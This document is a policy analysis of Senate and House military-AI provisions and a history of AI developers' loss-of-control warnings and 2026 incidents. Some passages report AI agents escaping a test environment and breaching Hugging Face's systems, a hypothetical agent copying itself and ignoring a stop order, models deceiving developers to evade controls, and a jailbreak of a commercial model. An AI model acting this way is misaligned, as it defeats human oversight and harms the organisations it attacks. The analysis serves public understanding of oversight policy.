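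Another clause, which has no such qualifications, requires operators to keep a means to deactivate any system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior". This comes closest to the concern about loss of control, but it's unlikely to have come from a developer's recent warnings, because the Pentagon adopted a similar rule in its 2020 principles on AI ethics, which the 2023 directive repeats.

In one respect the draft is weaker than the directive, which requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon at each of two stages. Section 1647 assigns both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, or to another person the defence secretary chooses, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo against the company. The Pentagon could keep its stricter procedure,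 but this section wouldn't require it to. The draft does add a three-year limit on each approval.

The director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Section 1647 omits Kelly's rule that no unsupervised weapon may enter service without the director's certificate. The director's office may also struggle to do the work, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

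The incident repository comes almost word for word from Kelly's bill. The military would have to report malfunctions and near misses, including cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but never fired. One example would be a drone that mistook a school bus for a troop carrier before its operator called off the attack. Kelly also wanted classified briefings for Congress at least twice a year on the repository's findings. The committee replaced the briefings with an annual report on how the Pentagon was administering the section, which might contain much less about failures.

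Two closing provisions weaken the section further. Under one, nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. The Pentagon could have cited the war with Iran to use this exception if the section had become law that summer. The other provision describes the section as temporary, until the technology matures enough to need "less direct oversight". Neither this clause nor Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons specifies who would judge when the technology was ready.

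### Surveillance and nuclear launch

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The bill's text is much weaker than that summary suggests because it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Amodei had objected to surveillance that is already lawful, such as buying Americans' location records without a warrant. The ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which looks like an attempt to cover purchased data. But the exemption appears to permit buying and searching such data if both are lawful.

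The section's scope is also a problem. Its requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting. If a defence agency used a chatbot to search purchased phone records for people who attended a protest in Ohio, the section might not apply, because no one would be choosing a target for a weapon. A lawyer could reply that a prohibition is different from a "requirement", and that Congress would be unlikely to ban domestic surveillance only for weapons, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by adding a sentence.

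OpenAI's amended contract is stricter in this respect because it rules out using commercially acquired data to deliberately monitor Americans, even where the law allows it. But the Senate text covers anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States, including foreign visitors, whom the contract doesn't mention.

The committee was much clearer on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon could not use AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute allowed it. This is the firmest ban in the section, but nuclear launch is not among the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI published. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, and the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human in the loop. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI for nuclear targeting.

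### The red lines in the House and Senate texts

The House bill leaves much more to the Pentagon. It orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. An early subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included sections on reporting AI incidents and deploying new models rapidly. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two bills' innovation provisions more broadly, and describes the House as more favourable to industry and the Senate as sometimes "more rigid".

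The House bill's AI provisions have received little coverage, so the bill may contain a relevant clause even where the table lists "none reported".

| Red line or safeguard | Directive of 2023 | Senate text, section 1647 | House text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic); none where other rules require human control (OpenAI) | Allows them with appropriate human judgment and senior review | Puts the same standard into law; bans lethal force without it | Orders a policy update | Standard was already policy; Anthropic's ban left out |
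| No mass domestic surveillance (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Not covered | Bans monitoring people in the US unless it is lawful; may apply only to weapons and targeting | None reported | New clause, but lawful surveillance left out |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit (OpenAI) | Not covered | No equivalent | None reported | Left out |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons (on neither developer's list) | Not covered | Banned | None reported | Already policy elsewhere; new as a legal ban |
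| Means to intervene or shut down | General duty | Detailed duties, many of them qualified | None reported | Principle was already policy; detail is new |
| Realistic testing | Required | Required, with more detailed criteria | None reported | Mostly already policy |
| Incident repository | None | Required | Incident reporting in a subcommittee draft | New |

### How much came from the dispute

Bloomberg Law attributed the Senate provisions to "Anthropic fears" in a headline, and some connection is plausible because all the bills came after the public argument in February and March. Gillibrand and Kelly introduced theirs before Trump signed his memorandum on military AI on 5 June, so they weren't responding to its publication. The January order on "any lawful use" and the punishment of Anthropic could still have prompted them.

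Kelly's bill concentrates on battlefield failures and omits surveillance, one of Anthropic's two red lines, so it does not appear to have been modelled on them. The war with Iran gave Kelly another reason to worry about battlefield failures. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described speculation that Claude had been involved in a missile strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. It also cited the scholar Kevin Baker, who attributed the strike to an outdated database and to a different system, Maven. Either explanation would be a reason to want records of how a weapon chose its target.

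The sponsors' own words don't settle the question. Kelly voted against the $1.15 trillion bill in committee, saying "We cannot write them another blank check" and citing its cost and the administration's conduct over Iran. He didn't mention Anthropic in the remarks that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported, but he was explaining his vote on the whole bill, and his reasons for writing the AI provision could have been different.

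The dispute is more likely to have influenced the surveillance clause. The directive covers weapons but not domestic surveillance, yet the committee put both in one short list of prohibitions, much as Anthropic had paired them. The dispute probably helped put surveillance on the committee's agenda, but it didn't persuade the committee to restrict surveillance that is already lawful.

Section 1646 may also reflect the dispute. It would require the Pentagon to brief Congress on its plans for the models on its generative AI platform. If officials added a model to those plans or removed one, they would have to tell the defence committees why within 30 days. That would make it harder to drop a developer without explanation. But the section also aims to bring more small businesses onto the platform, so senators had a reason unrelated to Anthropic to write it.

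Congress was interested in the risks of advanced AI before Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, enacted in December 2025, created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. According to LawAI, the committee's job includes policy on evaluating advanced AI and artificial general intelligence and reducing their risks. That law did more than section 1647 does to address loss of control, the risk developers have warned about.

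Section 1647 doesn't address the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was whether a supplier may prohibit some lawful uses of its product. It imposes duties on the defence secretary but gives developers no rights. If it became law, Anthropic could still refuse to supply Claude for lawful surveillance, and the Pentagon could still reject the company as a supplier for refusing.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that Kelly's provision would keep humans involved in the use of lethal force and so effectively override Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09. That is partly right, since the Pentagon could no longer drop the human-judgment standard by rewriting its own directive, but it would still have a lot of freedom to interpret the standard.

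### Where the bill stands

The House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 to 9, but the full Senate has not debated it. A motion on 14 July to move towards a debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. War on the Rocks reported that Democrats had blocked the bill in protest over the war with Iran. This also delayed the bill's AI rules, which Democrats had largely written.

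By mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig gave the proposed robotics command and limits on share buybacks by defence contractors as examples of unresolved differences. It did not list the AI rules, possibly because negotiators had agreed on them or because the firm's clients cared more about other provisions. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identified total defence spending as the hardest issue, followed by how Congress should respond to possible renewed military action against Iran. Defense Daily reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time".

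No agreed final text appears to have been published by early December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take control on 3 January 2027. If Congress hasn't passed the NDAA by then, both versions expire and the committees must start again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he would be well placed to revive the AI provisions. A new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

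## Case history: loss-of-control warnings, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged senators to license the most powerful AI models. This was a much stronger measure than the clause on deactivating misbehaving systems that the Senate committee wrote three years later. Two weeks after his request, Altman signed a statement on the risk of human extinction. Congress passed no licensing law. President Biden issued an executive order that lasted less than 15 months, and California eventually adopted a law much narrower than Altman's request.

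### Altman asks for a licence

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also asked for tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and for audits by experts who worked for neither the company nor the agency.

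The copying test was his most specific reference to loss of control. He didn't think the models of 2023 needed a licence, but he thought later ones would as developers approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said a computing-power threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models to license, but he preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He wanted the rules to be strictest for OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

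Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Peter Welch, another Democrat, said the country "absolutely" had to have an agency, but he had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before, so he already held the position Altman was supporting.

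Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was warier of a new agency. He said the interests an agency is meant to watch usually end up controlling it, and he asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue instead. IBM's witness did not want a new agency either.

The senators responded more to the remedy than to the danger. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but did not describe how. Senators spent much of the hearing on elections, copyright, privacy and children. Near the end, though,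 Blumenthal said that the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated.

Several senators responded to the testimony by endorsing licensing during the hearing. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a joint framework that combined Altman's proposed licensing body with Hawley's proposed right to sue. Two years later they introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to federal testing, including for loss of control. Congress passed neither proposal, but the two senators' persistence suggests that they had come to believe in the danger, or at least saw a lasting reason to act on it.

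Altman was one of several influences on these senators. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Blumenthal, Durbin and Chris Coons all said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Independent researchers were also warning of the risks. In March, thousands of people, including Marcus, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

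Graham also asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. "I think we shouldn't allow that," Altman said. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon does not completely prohibit this.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined several hundred researchers and public figures in a one-sentence statement. They declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

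The signatories proposed no policy, gave no probability or date, and didn't explain how extinction might happen. One could have been thinking of a model that escapes its developers, and another of terrorists who use a chatbot to design a virus. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The organizers were therefore seeking attention, and newspapers around the world covered the statement.

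The statement's effect on officials is much harder to isolate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put two scientists, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ahead of the company leaders. An official who took the warning seriously might have been persuaded by either group, or by their agreement. The release also cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future. It noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, so policymakers could not treat the statement as the view of the whole industry.

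### From promises to an executive order

The White House had summoned Altman and other chief executives in early May, before either warning. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that Congress showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping rules. The administration turned to measures that did not need Congress, and on 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust.

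The companies that joined the White House's voluntary commitment promised to test new models internally and through outside experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the tests were to cover self-replication as well as biological and cyber dangers. They also promised to share information about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards.

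The terms were mild. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Officials presented the deal as a first step, and in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* they promised an executive order and said they would pursue bipartisan legislation.

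Biden signed the order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, to make developers report to the government on certain powerful models. The order gives three examples of abilities that would make such a model a serious risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber attacks, and loss of control, which it describes as "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

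Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, these reports had to include the results of any tests of "self-replication or propagation". The reporting rules applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, well above outside estimates for GPT-4. They also applied to any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

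| Altman's request, May 2023 | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that grants and revokes licences | None | None | Dropped |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | Companies test, with no pass mark | Companies report test results, with no pass mark | Weakened |
| Independent audits | Some outside testing; no named auditor | Companies report their own results | Weakened |
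| A threshold, so that small developers are spared | Only models beyond the current frontier | 10^26 operations for most models | Adopted |

The self-replication test is better evidence of developers' influence than the dates alone. Altman proposed it in May, the companies accepted it in July, and Biden's staff put it in the order in October. But the idea came partly from outside the companies. The Alignment Research Center, an independent non-profit, had already tested GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself, and OpenAI had published the result in March 2023. The administration gave the companies some credit in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which says the order built on the commitments, which 15 companies had made by then.

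The warnings had contributed to a decision, though a weaker one than Altman had requested. Much of the order dealt with other matters, such as discrimination, jobs and privacy, and built on federal work that began before ChatGPT. Biden also had less technical reasons for concern. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI that summer and found more to worry about.

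### SB 1047: a warning meets a bill

A specific bill can test a company's general support for regulation. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, including harm from a model acting with little human oversight. Developers would also have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down fully, and hire an outside auditor every year.

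The bill included versions of the testing and auditing that Altman had wanted, but no licensing requirement. OpenAI opposed it. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also argued that AI needed federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones because of its consequences for national security.

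The federal argument has some merit. Altman had asked for a national agency from the start. Even Marcus, who favoured strict regulation, had told senators in 2023 that companies would struggle if Missouri and California had different rules. But Congress had passed nothing, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules in the meantime. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any provision of the bill, and that leaving California would not help a company because the bill covered anyone who did business there.

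In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected to letting the state punish developers for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and to creating a new state agency for frontier models. It preferred to let companies design their own safeguards and to hold them liable if a catastrophe showed they had been careless.

In August the legislature dropped the new agency from the bill, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a weaker duty of reasonable care. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain.

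A developer's effect on a decision is unusually well documented here. Anthropic made dated requests, the legislature met several of them within weeks, and Wiener acknowledged that he had accepted amendments from the company. But Anthropic used its influence to weaken enforcement, and it never gave the bill more than lukewarm support, even though it was the company most associated with warnings about catastrophe. It did have a serious argument, which was that nobody knew which precautions worked, so a regulator that prescribed them in advance might prescribe the wrong ones.

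The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He thought a California-only approach might "well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence.

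Newsom therefore rejected OpenAI's main argument while giving the company the result it wanted. His stated reasons do not fully explain the veto. If size was a poor measure of danger, as he argued, the remedy would have been a broader bill, but a year later he signed one with the same computing threshold. He was probably also worried about the state's economy. In the veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had spoken of the bill's possible "chilling effect" on open-source developers. Google, Meta, venture investors and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had all opposed the bill. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies had supported it.

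Newsom had clearly paid attention to the warnings, and he publicly accepted that the danger deserved a response, but they did not persuade him to sign the bill. He asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to help work out what California should do instead.

### Washington changes course

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers to report regularly, but had not finished it. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The change of administration is enough to explain the revocation, whether or not anyone in the new government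 had reassessed the evidence on loss of control. Because Congress had never put the reporting duties into law, the president could end them without its approval.

Vice President JD Vance set out the new position at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He had clearly heard the developers' warnings, but he told his audience to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, since the rules might serve the company more than the public.

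His suspicion was reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. The administration did not abandon the subject entirely. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into controlling AI systems and for tests of frontier models' national security risks.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. The committee chairman, Ted Cruz, was a Republican who wanted light regulation, and the hearing was about winning the AI race. Altman now asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025), which called his testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. He said it would be "disastrous" to make developers get the government's approval before releasing a model.

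Altman's shift was partly a change of emphasis. In 2023 he had already warned that a badly designed agency might let China move ahead, and he had proposed licences only for models more capable than existing ones. But a licensing agency would have to approve some models, so he had reversed himself on his central request. OpenAI had also become a much larger business with more to lose from a delay. The timing suggests that policymakers also influenced OpenAI, since Altman was speaking to a government that had rejected his earlier proposal and whose help the company wanted with energy and data centres.

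That spring, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the senator who proposed removing it, wanted to protect children and recording artists. She had questioned Altman about songwriters' rights in 2023. The vote left states free to legislate on loss of control, but it is poor evidence that senators were worried about it.

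### SB 53: a narrower law

Newsom's academic group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced a small bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he expanded the bill in line with the report's recommendations.

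| | SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| Full shutdown | Required | No equivalent |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the July draft would have required one from 2030 |
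| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care | No equivalent |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Could rise with the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their precautions against catastrophic risk and follow them, but it lets developers choose those precautions. It addresses loss of control more explicitly than Biden's order did. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

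In the earlier example, a software agent copies itself to another machine and ignores an order to stop. If engineers shut it down within the hour and nobody was hurt, the first clause would not apply. The second clause might apply, but only if the agent had deceived the company and the episode was serious enough. The developer would make that judgment first, so some warning signs could go unreported.

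Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It still preferred a federal standard but said that developers would keep advancing while Washington looked for a consensus. It also said the bill would require what it and other leading developers already did voluntarily. The endorsement therefore committed Anthropic to little new, although a law is harder to escape than a voluntary pledge.

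OpenAI had not opposed the bill outright in its August letter to Newsom, but had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or agreed to testing by a federal centre. After the signing, both OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law as a step towards consistent rules. The companies had become friendlier, but the bill had also changed substantially in their favour, and no longer exposed them to an audit or a lawsuit for failing to take reasonable care.

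The warnings had now figured in a decision that bound developers by law. The academics' report gave Newsom a basis for signing that he had lacked in 2024, and the Senate's July vote had removed the threat of a moratorium. Developers contributed mainly through their voluntary frameworks, and their arguments about extinction probably mattered less to the final text.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature", whereas Altman had told senators in 2023 to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory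 frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

Sacks's concern was plausible, because a start-up with 15 employees can't easily follow the AI laws of 50 states, while Anthropic can hire lawyers to do it. Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, so it was helping to preserve state regulation.

Amodei replied on 21 October that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that damaging them would make no sense. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, and said it preferred a single federal standard. He also listed policies on which the company agreed with Trump, including much of the AI Action Plan.

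The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 keeps small competitors out. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must still report incidents, but very few start-ups could afford to train one. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility. Wiener wrote SB 1047 without the company's support, and Anthropic's best-documented contribution was to weaken it. This record fits the charge that Anthropic shaped regulation to its liking better than the charge that it started the regulation. It does not show whether Anthropic did so to gain an advantage over rivals or because it thought the amended rules would work better.

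A senior policymaker responded to Clark's essay by attacking the company's motives. It's unclear whether the quarrel affected any decision. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Republicans in Congress had been trying to block those laws since May, five months before the essay appeared.

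## Case history: warnings and incidents in 2026

Before 2026, developers' warnings about loss of control were mostly about future models. During 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model because of its hacking ability, OpenAI's software agents broke into another company's systems, and a researcher left Anthropic to warn the public. Policymakers have different reasons to believe each kind of evidence. Companies have a financial stake in what they say, while an insider who resigns to speak may be giving up money. Officials can investigate an incident without trusting anyone's motives.

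### April: Anthropic holds back a model

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among its partners. According to TAG24's *Powell and Bessent scramble to meet with top US bank chiefs*, the company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic and its partners warned that attackers could use such a model to bring down banks or hospitals within hours.

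Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of the biggest US banks that week to discuss the model. *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026) dates the meeting to Tuesday, the day of Anthropic's announcement. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox News that the matter was urgent. He listed delaying the model's public release among the steps officials were taking, although Anthropic had itself announced that it would not release the model publicly.

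If the meeting was on the day of the announcement, officials probably knew about the model beforehand. Anthropic said it had discussed Mythos with the government, so private briefings may have had more effect than the public statement. The bank chiefs were already in Washington for another event, which made a quick meeting easier.

Less than six weeks earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but senior officials still took the company's technical claim seriously. The claim was specific, partners such as JPMorganChase could check the flaws in their own systems, and finance officials already understood the danger. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would leave them struggling to send money. But the warning was about criminals using a model, so Bessent's reaction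 doesn't show that he was worried about a model escaping its developers' control.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Trump issued an order on voluntary pre-release testing. The government introduced the testing scheme in early August. In mid-September the scheme's terms were still unclear and industry observers doubted its force, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report.

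### June: export controls on two models

On 9 June Anthropic released two more models. Harris and Cho noted that it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and offered the public Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Hoefer (2026) explained in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality.

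Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who warned senior officials about security risks in Anthropic's models, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Amazon's researchers had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5, using prompts that made it give out information about cyber attacks that its safeguards were meant to withhold. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Officials had a reason to believe the warning because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and could have lost money by giving it.

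The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials explained the decision through the press instead. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official said the company's response to the weakness had damaged the government's trust.

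Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities, in thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US government. As Anthropic understood it, officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were simple and already known, and that models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic wrote that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

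The government had a reasonable answer, though officials don't seem to have given it publicly. Two months earlier, in April, Anthropic had argued that a model of this class was too dangerous for general release. Its case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended on the safeguards, so a reported way around them was bound to alarm anyone who had believed that warning.

Officials may also have had a reason they did not give Anthropic. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the same jailbreak. Hoefer cautioned that this account rested on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. Most of what outsiders know comes from people with a stake in the dispute. If Anthropic's technical description is accurate, switching off both models was disproportionate to the danger.

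Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. Hoefer objected more generally that a series of AI enforcement decisions can add up to a rule without the public consultation that usually precedes one.

In late June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For 18 days, an administration that opposed heavy regulation decided whether a commercial model could stay on the market. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical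 facts".

### July: the Hugging Face break-in

In July, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and connected to the internet. Hundreds of agents then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Altman had asked senators in 2023 for tests of whether a model could escape onto outside computers. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also hacked into other organizations' systems.

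Several government actions that look like responses to the break-in had earlier origins. The voluntary testing scheme of early August followed from Trump's order in June. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while". On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

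Congress had some excuse for a slow response. OpenAI and outside investigators did not publish their detailed reports until 26 August, and members did not return from recess until 14 September.

### September: a resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported him.

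Coxon gave up equity, which suggests that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right. Outsiders don't know how much the equity was worth. His colleagues' support suggests that others shared his fears.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for action. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, described a broader response than the one to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, including from some lawmakers who rarely joined these debates. Ted Cruz, who had chaired the 2025 hearing on winning the AI race, said he was writing legislation on "catastrophic risks" with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

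Lawmakers' proposals varied widely. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, already had a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, asked for prudent policymaking and added that "we need AI to flourish". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a special committee on AI, and the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress.

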